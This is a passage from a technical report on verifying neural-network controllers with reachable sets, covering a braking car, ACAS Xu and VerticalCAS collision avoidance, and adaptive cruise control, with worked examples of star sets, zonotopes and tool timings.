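| 10 | 0.67 | 32.24 | 21.09 |
| 20 | 1.33 | 162.95 | 42.86 |
| 30 | 2.00 | 400.13 | 63.98 |
| 40 | 2.67 | 532.1 | 83.3 |
| 50 | 3.33 | 831 | 104.44 |

The approximate scheme takes about 2 seconds per step throughout. The exact scheme slows from about 2.5 seconds per step at the start to 30 seconds per step over the last ten, because the number of stars grows. If just one neuron split every star at every step, the number would grow far more, reaching 2⁵⁰ by the end. The small initial set probably limited the growth, since few neurons can be unstable over a range of half a metre and 0.3 m/s.

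The boxes lose very little precision here. The measured difference between the computed and exact bounds was almost zero for the first 45 steps and small for the last five. This is partly due to the plant. After one step, the nearest car in the star is also the fastest, and the farthest is the slowest. These two extremes determine the next range of distances, and the exact set contains both. The box adds other combinations, such as a car that is both nearest and slowest, but for a coasting car these do not widen any later range.

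Boxes can overestimate the reachable set by much more with other plants. If the initial set is a square and the plant rotates the state by 45 degrees at every step, the true set only turns, but each enclosing box is √2 times as wide as the one before. After ten steps, the box is 32 times as wide as the original square. This growth from repeated enclosure is called the wrapping effect.

### Earlier methods with polytopes and boxes

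Researchers were already merging sets after each step before they used stars in control loops. In *Reachable Set Estimation and Safety Verification for Piecewise Linear Systems*, Xiang, Tran and colleagues (2018) studied plants that switch between several linear models. They computed the network's outputs as a union of polytopes, but the number of polytopes grew quickly, so after each step they replaced the union with its convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains it. A convex hull is never larger than the interval hull, the smallest box around the set, but it takes a lot of computation, so Tran and colleagues chose boxes for the braking system.

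The 2018 example has two state variables, two linear models that alternate, and a network with four hidden neurons. Both state variables start between −1 and 1, and the unsafe region is the square where both lie between 3 and 5. The method proved the system safe for five steps. Over ten steps the computed set touched the square, so the verdict was unknown, although none of 400 simulated trajectories entered it. The paper's equations pair each state with its own command, but a program that stores states and commands in separate polytopes cannot recover the pairs. Tran and colleagues attribute the method's failure on the braking system to this.

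Xiang and Johnson (2018), in *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification for Neural Network Control Systems*, used boxes instead, which let them handle activation functions other than ReLU. They divided the network's input set into cells and bounded the output for each cell. For a linear plant, they then computed the next state set as the Minkowski sum of AX and BU, where X is the set of states and U the set of commands. Finer cells improve U, and in a ten-step example, dividing each input range into 20 parts instead of five gave tighter sets. However fine the cells are, though, the sum pairs every state in X with every command in U and so loses the dependency of the command on the state.

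### Polytopes that adapt to the set

A box always has faces parallel to the axes. In *Automated Reachability Analysis of Neural Network-Controlled Systems via Adaptive Polytopes*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2022) choose new face directions at every step so that the enclosing polytope fits the reachable set more closely. Each face corresponds to an inequality cᵢx ≤ dᵢ, where cᵢ gives the face's direction and dᵢ its position.

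The program computes the face directions from the weight matrices. Let the rows of C be the current directions. If a layer multiplies its input by an invertible matrix W, the program uses the rows of CW⁻¹, which are the face directions of the resulting polytope. If W has no inverse, the program uses the pseudo-inverse, which gives reasonable directions but not always the exact ones. At a ReLU layer, it adds a face for each coordinate, because ReLU can cut the set off at zero. It then discards directions that are nearly parallel to others. For the rotating plant above, the faces would turn with the square and the enclosure would not grow.

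To find the position of each face, Entesari and Fazlyab first rewrite the loop as one ReLU network. Since

x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x),

two extra neurons per state variable can carry the state unchanged through every layer, and the last layer can then compute Ax + Bu. As with shared weights in a star, the state and the command never become separate sets. *BernBRS* (2026) uses a similar exact merge for networks whose activation functions are Bernstein polynomials. These functions can equal the identity on a chosen interval, so one copy neuron per state variable is enough.

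The position dᵢ is the largest value that cᵢx takes over the reachable set. The program finds it by branch and bound. It splits the box of initial states into smaller boxes, bounds cᵢx for each one with DeepPoly, and drops those that cannot contain the maximum, until the bound is within a chosen tolerance. For step k, it chains k copies of the loop and starts again from the initial box. The polytope for one step is not the input to the next, so its excess volume does not accumulate.

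On a plant with two state variables, the adaptive polytopes were much tighter than the sets from earlier methods, but took 10 seconds to compute, compared with 1 to 6 seconds for those methods. For a quadrotor model with six state variables, the program solved 426 maximisation problems in 214 seconds to cover 12 steps. One earlier method took 19 seconds and another took 2,170. The quadrotor's initial position varied by only 2 to 10 cm in each direction. Larger initial sets or more state variables could be a problem, because in the worst case the number of smaller boxes grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

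### Safe speeds for each distance

Tran and colleagues verified the requirement for 60 steps, or four seconds, for the braking car that starts between 97 and 97.5 m away. To find the highest safe speed at other distances, they divided the distances from 10 to 100 m into nine ranges. For each range, they started from a speed they could verify, then raised the upper speed limit by a fixed increment and repeated the 50-step analysis until they could no longer prove safety. The last column below gives the highest speed from which full braking can stop the car within the shortest distance in the range, using the study's estimate of v²/25 metres for the braking distance.

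| Initial distance (m) | Highest verified speed (m/s) | Limit for full braking (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 10–20 | 4 | 15.8 |
| 20–30 | 7 | 22.4 |
| 30–40 | 8 | 27.4 |
| 40–50 | 10 | 31.6 |
| 50–60 | 15 | over 35 |
| 60–70 | 19 | over 35 |
| 70–80 | 21 | over 35 |
| 80–90 | 24 | over 35 |
| 90–100 | 26 | over 35 |

The network's verified speeds are far below the physical limit, especially at short distances. Some of the difference comes from the requirement, which limits a car that is not yet braking at 10 m to 11.2 m/s. Training may explain some of the rest, since every run began about 100 m away. But even at 90 to 100 m, the verified limit of 26 m/s (94 km/h) is below the highest training speed of 100 km/h.

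The search stops at the first unknown verdict, so the table does not show that higher speeds are dangerous. The search increment also limits the precision, so the method might have verified a slightly higher speed than the one in the table.

### What the proof leaves out

The 60-step proof ends after four seconds, but the simulated stop took more than eight, so the proof does not cover the last few metres, where the car comes closest to the obstacle. If the requirement holds at step 60, full braking from that moment would still stop the car in time, but there is no proof that the network would brake that hard.

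The proof also depends on the car model. The researchers ran the model and CARLA from the same initial state and found that the results matched well, but they did not bound the difference or account for it in the reachable sets. The model ignores the effect of braking on distance within the same step. This simplification errs on the safe side, because at full braking it moves the car up to 2.8 cm too far per step. But an error in the 80-neuron network could make the predicted braking too weak or too strong. With a proven bound on that error, the researchers could include it in every step as a disturbance, which would add weights to each star.

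The model omits perception by giving the controller the true distance and speed, whereas a real car has to estimate the distance from a camera or another sensor. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) replaces the camera with a network that generates an image from the distance and four small random inputs, and a braking controller takes that image as input. A proof for this system covers only images that the generator can produce.

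The analysis covered distances up to 60 m and speeds up to 30 m/s, divided into 10,000 cells, with 20 control steps per second. Simulations found crashes from 3,463 cells. For the rest, the program first computed one step at a time and enlarged each result to whole cells. This proved no cell safe, even where the car was far from the obstacle and almost stationary. At 0.3 m/s a car moves 1.5 cm in one step, which takes some states across the edge of a cell. The program then includes the entire neighbouring cell, which is 60 cm long, and after enough steps the computed set reaches the obstacle. Computing three steps before each enlargement proved 2,669 cells safe and left 3,868 undecided. Slower control made the proof easier. At five steps per second, only 3.5% of the cells were undecided, although simulations found crashes from 4.4% more cells than before.

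In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) resolved 1,116 of the 3,868 undecided cells. For 1,105 of these, they did not need to analyse the network, because the car slows down even without braking and would stop before the obstacle. In the version of the benchmark in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026), this deceleration is 2.53 m/s², which stops a car travelling at 10 m/s within about 20 m, whatever the network commands. The other 2,752 cells are still undecided after 120 GPU-hours of experiments.

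## Aircraft collision avoidance: when the number of sets explodes

In the braking case, the exact scheme slowed from 2.5 to 30 seconds per step as its stars multiplied, even though the initial set was small. Researchers have studied this growth, called set explosion, mostly on ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. ACAS Xu advises one aircraft (the ownship) how to turn when another (the intruder) comes near. The original design stores its advice in a table of about 2 gigabytes, which may be too large for certified aircraft hardware, so researchers trained 45 neural networks to reproduce the table in a few megabytes.

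Each network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons. Its five inputs are the distance to the intruder, the direction to the intruder, the intruder's relative heading and the speeds of the two aircraft. Its five outputs are scores for the possible advisories: clear of conflict (no turn needed), a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees per second. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. The previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which of the 45 networks runs.

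Most studies check one network at a time against ten open-loop properties. Property 3, for example, forbids the "clear of conflict" advisory when the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Properties 1 to 4 apply to all 45 networks and the other six apply to one network each, for a total of 186 cases.

### Why 300 neurons do not give 2³⁰⁰ stars

For a network with 300 neurons, the exact method can produce up to 2³⁰⁰ stars, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Tran and colleagues counted 421 for one network on the input set of property 3, fewer than the 512 that nine neurons would produce if each split every star.

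Part of the explanation is that the networks have only five inputs. In the first layer, each neuron's zero boundary is a hyperplane, a flat surface that divides the input space in two. Fifty hyperplanes cut five-dimensional space into at most

C(50, 0) + C(50, 1) + … + C(50, 5) = 2,369,936

regions, where C(50, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the 50. Each region corresponds to one sign pattern, so the first layer has at most 2.4 million patterns instead of 2⁵⁰, which is about 10¹⁵. Inside each region the layer is affine, so the boundaries of the next layer's neurons are flat there too and the same limit applies again. For all six layers, this gives at most about 2 × 10³⁸ stars.

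That is still far too many to compute. The count falls to hundreds or thousands only because a small input set crosses few of the boundaries, and it varies widely between cases. The same program took 1,481 seconds for Property 1 on another network, compared with 31 seconds for the network with 421 stars.

Tran and colleagues also tested a stricter version of property 3 on those 421 stars and found that 60 of them violated it. Building the complete counter input set from the 60 stars took about one second. The set does not show how probable the violating inputs are, but ProbStars, used in a later case, can estimate that probability.

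### Following one branch at a time

The splits form a tree. Its root is the input star, each unstable neuron adds a fork, and each leaf is an output star with its own sign pattern. *Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks* (Bak, Tran and colleagues, 2020) treats the exact method as a search through this tree. The paper's program keeps a waiting list of stars, with the layer and neuron each has reached. It takes one star from the list, moves it past one neuron and puts one or two stars back. When a star leaves the last layer, the program stops if the star intersects the unsafe set.

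NNV's original method moved all the stars through one layer before starting the next, which is close to a breadth-first search. A depth-first search always continues with the star that is furthest through the network. With a limit of ten minutes per case, breadth-first search solved about 90 of the 180 cases for properties 1 to 4, and depth-first search solved about 120. Most of the gain came from networks that violate the property, because a depth-first search can reach a violation early, whereas both searches have to visit every leaf for a safe network.

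Depth-first search also needs much less memory. It stores at most one waiting star for each fork on the current path, which is never more than 300 for these networks, whereas breadth-first search may have to store every star in a layer. The branches are also independent, so several processor cores can work on them at once. On the network with 421 stars, Tran and colleagues' program took 790 seconds on one core and 80 seconds on ten.

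The rough bounds also save computation by letting a verifier skip linear programs. Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues explain in *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance* that Bak's tool nnenum gets these bounds from a zonotope around the star and shrinks the zonotope as the search proceeds.

Suppose a neuron receives x₁ + x₂ − 1, with x₁ and x₂ both between −1 and 1. When the neuron is active, x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1, and since neither input exceeds 1, neither can be below 0. The box around the inputs therefore shrinks to [0, 1] in each dimension, and the quick estimate for another neuron's input, x₁ − x₂, tightens from [−2, 2] to [−1, 1].

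With these and other improvements, Bak and colleagues solved all 180 cases on a laptop, each in under ten minutes.

### Splitting only where the proof fails

Many cases do not need exact analysis. When Tran and colleagues used NNV to check property 3 on all 45 networks, the zonotope method verified two networks in 3 seconds, and the triangle star method verified 29 in 52 seconds. The exact method verified 42 and found violations in the other three, but took 1,371 seconds. A program that tries the triangle method first has to split stars for only 16 networks.

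nnenum uses this approach inside each network too. It starts with an over-approximation of the whole input set. If that fails to prove the property, it splits the star at one neuron and tries the over-approximation again on each half. According to *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022), nnenum combines three types of zonotope with the triangle method.

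The two-neuron network shows how this saves work. Suppose the specification is u ≤ 2.5. The triangle method gives an upper bound of 3, so the program splits the star at the first neuron. Where z₁ ≤ 0, the first neuron outputs 0 and the triangle for the second gives an upper bound of 2, so this half meets the specification. Where z₁ ≥ 0, the bound is still 3, so the program splits that half at the second neuron and gets an upper bound of 2 on both parts. This proves the property with three stars instead of four. In a deep network the saving can be far greater, because a branch that passes early would otherwise have kept splitting in every later layer.

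### Splitting inputs

A program can also divide the input set. Halving the range of one input narrows the bounds of every neuron and may make many of them stable. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024), which describes a zonotope-based tool from the French research institute CEA-List, recommends this for networks with few inputs and many unstable neurons. ACAS Xu has five inputs. LinearizeNN, a benchmark based on an aircraft taxiing controller, has four inputs and up to 500 unstable neurons. A run that split neurons proved 19 of LinearizeNN's 60 properties before the time limit and left the rest unknown.

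In the two-neuron example, splitting x₁ at 0 and then at 0.5 produces three boxes, with upper bounds of 1.33, 1.8 and 2.4 on u. This proves u ≤ 2.5 using the same number of sets as neuron splitting. But if the limit were exactly 2, input splitting would never finish, because the first neuron stays unstable in any box around the corner (1, −1), however small, and its triangle allows an output slightly above the true one. Neuron splitting would finish, because a star is exact once it has no unstable neurons left.

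More precise sets can also reduce the number of splits. The PyRAT study compares ordinary zonotopes with constrained zonotopes, whose weights also obey linear constraints, as in a star set. Ordinary zonotopes were slightly faster on LinearizeNN, but constrained zonotopes were faster overall on ACAS Xu because their precision saved more time than their extra computation took.

### CORA's batches of zonotopes

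For networks in isolation, CORA uses ordinary zonotopes. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), it splits both inputs and neurons and sends the resulting sets through the network in batches on a GPU. Zonotopes suit GPUs because the calculations are mostly matrix products and sums, with no linear programs.

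CORA also uses the specification to narrow the search. After each pass it encloses the inputs that might still be unsafe and analyses only those. The two-neuron network shows the idea. Its output zonotope was

u = 1 + x₁ + 0.5β₁ + 0.5β₂,

with β₁ and β₂ between −1 and 1. Suppose again that u must not exceed 2.5. Even with both β at 1, u can exceed 2.5 only if x₁ > 0.5, so three quarters of the input square is already safe. For x₁ between 0.5 and 1, both neurons' inputs lie in [−0.5, 2], which gives a steeper and narrower band, and the new zonotope is

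u = 0.4 + 1.6x₁ + 0.2β₁ + 0.2β₂.

Its maximum is 2.4, so the property holds. The proof took two passes and no splitting, although the first zonotope was no more precise than before.

In the 2025 competition, CORA came fourth among seven tools, NNV fifth and nnenum sixth. α,β-CROWN, which passes linear bounds through the network on a GPU, came first. The ranking does not show which tool is fastest on ACAS Xu, because the competition also included image classifiers and other large networks, and CORA entered only nine benchmarks. Each tool had 116 seconds per ACAS Xu case.

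### Timings since 2019

Tran and colleagues introduced their star method in 2019 and compared it with Reluplex, a solver that combines logical search with linear programming. They used 17 cases in which the property holds. Every method verified property 3 on the network with 421 stars, and the times below are for that case.

| Method | Cores | Time (s) | Cases verified, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
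| Reluplex | 1 | 653 | 17 |
| Exact polyhedra | 90 | 1,153 | 10 |
| Exact stars | 90 | 31 | 17 |
| Triangle stars | 1 | 7.5 | 14 |
| DeepPoly's method, in NNV | 1 | 6.4 | 6 |
| DeepZ's method, in NNV | 1 | 0.1 | 5 |

The exact star method was on average 19 times as fast as Reluplex, but this depended on using 90 cores. On one core, it took 790 seconds on this network and was slower than Reluplex.

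These times are now mostly of historical interest. A year later, according to nnenum's project page, nnenum solved every ACAS Xu case in the 2020 competition in under 10 seconds. In the 2026 timings given earlier, for the input set of property 1, NNV averaged 5.9 seconds per network and CORA 0.16. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* also reports that CORA's output ranges in those runs were by far the widest. Without splitting or refinement, CORA may therefore finish quickly without determining whether the property holds.

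Some implementations still have trouble with the benchmark. In Antal and colleagues' tests with HyPro, the exact analysis of property 2 timed out on three networks.

### Five networks in a loop

None of the ten open-loop properties requires the aircraft to avoid a collision. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues therefore defined ten encounters in which the two aircraft would collide if neither turned. Both fly at the same altitude and at constant speed, and the intruder flies straight. The ownship's initial position varies by ±5,000 ft in one direction and ±200 ft in the other. A near mid-air collision occurs when the aircraft come within 500 ft of each other horizontally and 100 ft vertically.

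When the aircraft are at the same altitude, the system uses only five of the 45 networks, one for each previous advisory. Every two seconds, the current network outputs an advisory, which sets the turn rate for the next two seconds and determines which network runs next.

If a set of states can lead to two advisories, the program has to follow both. A star makes it possible to separate them exactly. Each score is an affine function of the weights, yᵢ = cᵢ + vᵢα, so advisory i has the lowest score where

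(vᵢ − vⱼ)α ≤ cⱼ − cᵢ for every other advisory j.

With five advisories, there are four such inequalities. Adding them to the predicate leaves exactly the states for which the system issues advisory i. Each non-empty part then continues with its own turn rate and network.

When a faster intruder approaches from behind, for example, the ownship turns right if it starts to the right of the intruder's path and left if it starts to the left. A program that applied both turns to the whole set would include trajectories in which the ownship starts on the right and turns left across the intruder's path, which the real system never does.

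nnenum first uses an over-approximation to check whether several advisories are possible and divides the set only if they are. NNV's algorithm gives each possible advisory a copy of the whole set, so to limit the error the researchers divide the initial set beforehand. NNV does record which advisory belongs to which set. If every set allows two advisories, this record keeps the number of sets at 512 after ten steps. Combining every set with all five advisories would produce 781,250.

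Both tools verified all ten encounters. nnenum took an average of 172 seconds per encounter, and NNV took 140,819 seconds, or about 39 hours. Much of the difference comes from how the tools handle the plant. The networks take distances and angles as inputs, which are nonlinear functions of the positions, so NNV adds them as three extra state variables and uses CORA to enclose the solutions of nine nonlinear differential equations. nnenum runs simulations inside each set and fits a linear model to them. The study gives no bound on the error of this fit, so nnenum's results are weaker evidence than NNV's.

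In the encounter with the intruder behind, the two programs' simulated positions differed sideways by 243 ft on average and by up to about 1,100 ft, more than twice the 500 ft collision distance. The researchers suggest different solvers or slightly different plant models as possible causes. The verdicts still agree because the ownship stays much further than 500 ft from the intruder.

The angles also caused problems because they jump from π to −π when the intruder passes directly behind the ownship. In an earlier version of the study, *Neural Network Verification Methods for Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Properties*, NNV ran out of memory on the same encounter when both position coordinates were uncertain, because the sets kept splitting.

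### Working backwards from a collision

The ten encounters fix both speeds and headings, so they cover a tiny part of the conditions in which ACAS Xu should work. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) tried to cover all those conditions by computing backwards from collisions to see whether any normal encounter leads to one.

They also changed the system slightly, so that the program rounds the state to the centre of a grid cell before a network runs. All states in a cell then receive the same advisory, which the program can find by running the network once. It doesn't have to pass a star or zonotope through the network, so the number of neurons no longer matters.

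The plant is simple to run backwards. If the velocity has components vₓ and v_y and the aircraft turns at a constant rate c, then

dvₓ/dt = −c v_y, dv_y/dt = c vₓ.

These equations are linear, so one second of flight multiplies the state by a fixed matrix, and the inverse matrix gives the state one second earlier. The program stores the states as stars, under the name AH-polytopes, and computes this step exactly.

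The analysis then proceeds as follows:

1. Divide all collision states into cells, and attach to each cell the advisory that was in force just before.
2. Compute the set of states one second earlier under that advisory.
3. For each grid cell that overlaps this set, run the five networks that could have been active and keep the cells where the output is the assumed advisory.
4. If some cells drop out, split the set along the cell boundaries. Repeat from step 2 with whatever remains.

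A branch is safe when no earlier states remain. If a branch reaches a state where the aircraft are more than 60,760 ft apart, beyond the system's range, the rounded system can go from a normal start to a collision.

With cells of 500 ft, 100 ft/s and 1.5 degrees, there are 1,267,200 sets of collision states. The program usually found a path to a collision in less than a minute. Rounding could have caused these collisions, so Bak and Tran ran simulations from the same starting points with the original networks. The aircraft still collided.

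In one encounter, a fast intruder approaches a slow ownship, which begins to turn as soon as the intruder is in range but cannot get away in time. In another, the ownship is already moving away from the intruder's path, and the system turns it back into that path. In a third collision, the system switches from weak left to strong right a few seconds before impact, just as the angle to the intruder jumps from −π to π. The researchers consider this jump a likely cause.

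The assumptions favoured the system: the sensors were perfect, the intruder flew straight and the ownship followed every advisory immediately. Random simulation would probably have missed many of these collisions. For aircraft at the same altitude, there were on average 17 collisions per 1.5 million random encounters. In 150 million such encounters, the ownship never flew faster than 452 ft/s in a collision, but the backward analysis found a collision at 882 ft/s.

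Bak and Tran proved the rounded system safe when the ownship flies at 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s. The proof covered 3.7 million sets and took 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors. It does not carry over to the original networks, because elsewhere in a cell they may give a different advisory from the one at its centre. The proof also checks for collisions only once a second, and two aircraft approaching head-on at these speeds could cross the whole 1,000 ft collision zone between checks.

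### VerticalCAS: climb or descend

VerticalCAS, a related system that advises pilots to climb or descend, is one of the benchmarks in the 2026 competition that Sasaki and colleagues describe. It has nine networks, one for each previous advisory, with five hidden layers of 20 ReLU neurons. The inputs are the intruder's altitude h relative to the ownship, the ownship's climb rate v and the time until the aircraft meet horizontally. The plant moves in steps of one second:

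h(k+1) = h(k) − v(k) − a(k)/2, v(k+1) = v(k) + a(k),

where a is the acceleration the pilot chooses. Most advisories allow three values of a, and the tools considered two strategies. The pilot always takes either the middle value or the worst one, meaning the one that brings the ownship closer to the intruder.

At the start, the intruder is 129 to 133 ft below a descending ownship and 25 seconds away. The vertical distance must stay above 100 ft for ten steps.

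| Initial climb rate (ft/s) | Middle acceleration | Worst acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| −19.5 | Verified | Verified |
| −22.5 | Verified | Falsified |
| −25.5 | Falsified | Falsified |
| −28.5 | Falsified | Falsified |

CORA and CROWN-Reach, a tool built on the same kind of linear bounds as α,β-CROWN, returned all eight verdicts in under 0.4 seconds each. JuliaReach analysed only the middle strategy and produced the same verdicts. In the verified cases, CROWN-Reach confirmed at every step that only one advisory was possible, so it never had to split a set between two networks.

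The networks are not to blame for the last two rows. After two steps,

h(2) = h(0) − 2v(0) − 1.5a(0) − 0.5a(1),

and no advisory allows more than g/3, or 10.7 ft/s². If the ownship starts 129 ft above the intruder with a climb rate of −25.5 ft/s, even this acceleration leaves a vertical distance of 99.5 ft. At −28.5 ft/s, every allowed starting altitude leads to a violation. Only the row for −22.5 ft/s depends on the pilot. If the networks advise a climb from the first step, the middle acceleration of 9.4 ft/s² keeps the aircraft at least 102.8 ft apart, while the worst, 8.1 ft/s², lets the distance fall to 97.7 ft.

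The aircraft are still at least 15 seconds apart horizontally when the ten steps end, so a falsified verdict does not mean a collision, and a verified verdict does not cover the moment when they meet.

Neither strategy covers a pilot who varies the response. With three choices at each of ten steps, there are up to 3¹⁰, or 59,049, acceleration sequences. A tool could avoid following each one by treating the acceleration as an interval, but this would make the reachable set larger.

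## Adaptive cruise control: passing the control set to a continuous-time plant

The braking car moved in discrete steps, so a matrix product gave its next states exactly. A real car moves continuously between commands, so a program has to follow the whole set of states through that motion. The cruise-control benchmark illustrates this well because its plant is almost linear and its network is small. It also shows what a program can lose when it uses one kind of set for the network and another for the plant.

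### Two cars and a safe distance

Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues (2019), in *Verification of Closed-loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, published the benchmark with four controllers of 3, 5, 7 and 10 hidden layers. The yearly competition uses the one with five layers of 20 ReLU neurons. The network drives the rear car, called the ego car, behind a lead car. Each car has a position x, a speed v and an acceleration a, which makes six state variables, and each obeys

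dx/dt = v, dv/dt = a, da/dt = −2a + 2c − 0.0001v²,

where c is the commanded acceleration. The first two terms of the last equation make the car approach the command over about half a second. The third is air drag, which at 30 m/s lowers the acceleration by about 0.045 m/s².

At the start, the lead car is at 90 to 110 m and travels at 32 to 32.2 m/s. The ego car is at 10 to 11 m and travels at 30 to 30.2 m/s. The lead driver then brakes with c = −2 m/s². For the next 5 seconds, the distance between the cars must satisfy

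x_lead − x_ego ≥ 10 + 1.4v_ego,

or about 52 m at the initial speed. The network issues a new command every 0.1 seconds.

This specification has a wide margin. In the worst case, the cars start 79 m apart. If the ego car commanded zero acceleration throughout, the distance would shrink to about 67.5 m after 5 seconds, so the car would satisfy the specification without braking. A constant command would have to exceed roughly 0.9 m/s² to violate it within those 5 seconds. A proof therefore has to show that the network does not speed the car up much, and it can succeed despite some over-approximation.

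### One control period with a linear plant

Within a control period the command does not change. A program can express this by adding the command to the state as an extra variable with zero derivative:

z = (x, u), dx/dt = f(x, u), du/dt = 0.

The cruise-control system then has seven variables, since the lead car's command is a known constant. *Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems by Integrating Taylor Models and Zonotopes* (Schilling, Forets and Guadalupe, 2021) uses this extended system in the tool JuliaReach. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics and Controllers* (2026) also uses the extended system.

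The extra variable matters because programs usually divide the period into smaller time steps. Trapiello, Combastel and Zolghadri (2023), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes*, give a short example with two steps under the same command:

x(1) = −x(0) + u, x(2) = −x(1) + u,

where x(0) and u both lie between −1 and 1. Substituting the first equation into the second gives x(2) = x(0), so the true range is [−1, 1]. A program that only adds ranges gets [−2, 2] after the first step and [−3, 3] after the second, because it lets the command change halfway through the period.

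For a linear plant dx/dt = Ax + Bu, the extended system is dz/dt = Mz with

M = [ A B ; 0 0 ],

and its solution after a time step r is

z(r) = e^(Mr) z(0), where e^(Mr) = I + Mr + (Mr)²/2! + (Mr)³/3! + …

The matrix exponential e^(Mr) is a fixed matrix, so multiplying by it is an affine map. The program multiplies the centre and generators of a zonotope, or the centre and basis vectors of a star, by this matrix. The result is exact except for the error from truncating the exponential's series, which the program can bound.

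For one car without drag, the exponential over a full control period of 0.1 seconds gives

a(0.1) = 0.819a + 0.181c,

v(0.1) = v + 0.0906a + 0.0094c,

x(0.1) = x + 0.1v + 0.0047a + 0.0003c.

A braking command of −2 m/s² thus slows the car by only 2 cm/s before the next command arrives, and leaves it less than a millimetre behind where it would otherwise have been.

These formulas cover the end of the step, but the specification must hold at every moment. Between 0 and r, each trajectory stays close to the straight line that joins its two end points. In each coordinate, the gap is at most

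(r²/8) · max |d²zᵢ/dt²|,

where the maximum runs over the step. A program can therefore enclose the initial set and the final set in one convex set and enlarge it by this gap. With zonotopes, write c and gⱼ for the centre and generators before the step, and c′ and gⱼ′ for those after it. The enclosing zonotope has centre (c + c′)/2 and generators

(c − c′)/2, (gⱼ + gⱼ′)/2 and (gⱼ − gⱼ′)/2 for every j.

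Enclosing the sets at the start and end of a step in one zonotope doubles the number of generators and adds one, but the program uses this larger zonotope only to check safety during the step. It starts the next step from the exact set at the end. For two cars whose accelerations differ by 2 m/s², the distance between them deviates from linear interpolation by at most 2.5 mm during a step of 0.1 seconds, which is negligible beside a safety distance of 52 m.

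### Linearising a nonlinear plant

With drag, no fixed matrix maps the states exactly. A standard method, which CORA offers, replaces the dynamics with their tangent at a point z* near the middle of the set and bounds what is left over:

f(z) = f(z*) + J(z − z*) + L(z),

where f now stands for the extended dynamics, including the zero derivative of u, and J is the matrix of its partial derivatives at z*. By Taylor's theorem, the i-th entry of the remainder L is

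Lᵢ(z) = ½ (z − z*)ᵀ Hᵢ(ξ) (z − z*),

where Hᵢ is the matrix of second derivatives of fᵢ and ξ is some point between z* and z. The solution after one step is

z(r) = z* + e^(Jr)(z(0) − z*) + ∫₀ʳ e^(J(r−s)) (f(z*) + L(z(s))) ds.

The terms without L form an affine map of z(0), as in the linear case. The program treats L as an unknown disturbance within its bounds and adds its effect by Minkowski sum.

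The bounds on L must hold for every state during the step, but the program has not yet computed those states. It therefore starts with a candidate set for them, bounds L over that set, and computes the reachable set with that bound. If the reachable set lies inside the candidate set, the bound is valid. Otherwise, the program repeats the computation with a larger candidate set or a shorter step.

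In the cruise-control model, drag is the only nonlinear term, and

−μv² = μv*² − 2μv*v − μ(v − v*)², with μ = 0.0001.

The last part, the remainder, is at most 10⁻⁶ m/s³ when the speed is within 0.1 m/s of v*, as it is at the start. A speed range ten times as wide would raise it to only 10⁻⁴ m/s³. Any serious over-approximation in this benchmark must therefore come from the network or from the way the program connects the network to the plant.

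### One period of a scalar plant

Consider the plant

dx/dt = u − 0.1x²

with x between 0.8 and 1.2, a control period of 0.2 seconds, and the network u = −x from the opening example of this report. Neither of the network's two ReLU neurons is unstable on this range, so one weight α between −1 and 1 describes the state and the command exactly:

x = 1 + 0.2α, u = −1 − 0.2α.

Linearising at x* = 1 gives

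dx/dt = u + 0.1 − 0.2x + L, with L = −0.1(x − 1)².

Take the whole period as one step and guess that x stays between 0.5 and 1.3. Then L lies between −0.025 and 0. Since e^(−0.04) is 0.961 and (1 − 0.961)/0.2 is about 0.196,

x(0.2) = 0.961x(0) + 0.196(u + 0.1 + L) = 0.784 + 0.153α + 0.196L.

This puts the final state between about 0.626 and 0.938. The second derivative of x is −0.2x · dx/dt, which is at most 0.36 in absolute value over the guessed range, so a trajectory stays within 0.002 of the straight line joining its endpoints. All states during the period therefore lie between 0.624 and 1.202, which is inside the guessed range, so the bound on L was valid.

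A second pass can use the smaller range. L is now between −0.0145 and 0, and the lower end of the final set rises to 0.628.

Suppose the program instead passes the plant two separate ranges, [0.8, 1.2] for the state and [−1.2, −0.8] for the command. Their weights are then independent, so the contributions 0.192 and 0.039 add instead of partly cancelling.

| Set | Range | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Initial states | [0.8, 1.2] | 0.4 |
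| True states after 0.2 s | [0.630, 0.937] | 0.31 |
| Computed, dependency kept | [0.628, 0.938] | 0.31 |
| Computed, dependency lost | [0.548, 1.016] | 0.47 |

The drag-like term and its remainder add almost no over-approximation, but losing the dependency between the control and the state makes the computed set grow over a period in which the true set shrinks by almost a quarter.

### From stars to zonotopes in NNV

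Akinwande and colleagues classify set-propagation tools as monolithic or compositional. A monolithic tool uses the same kind of set for the network and the plant. CORA does this with polynomial zonotopes, as described in the oscillating-cart case. A compositional tool analyses the network and the plant separately, so it can use a specialised method for each, but it has to convert sets between the two.

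NNV uses star sets for the network and CORA's zonotopes for a nonlinear plant. Converting a zonotope to a star is exact because a zonotope is a star with a box as its predicate. Converting a star to a zonotope is exact only if the star is already a zonotope, and after a single split at a neuron it usually isn't.

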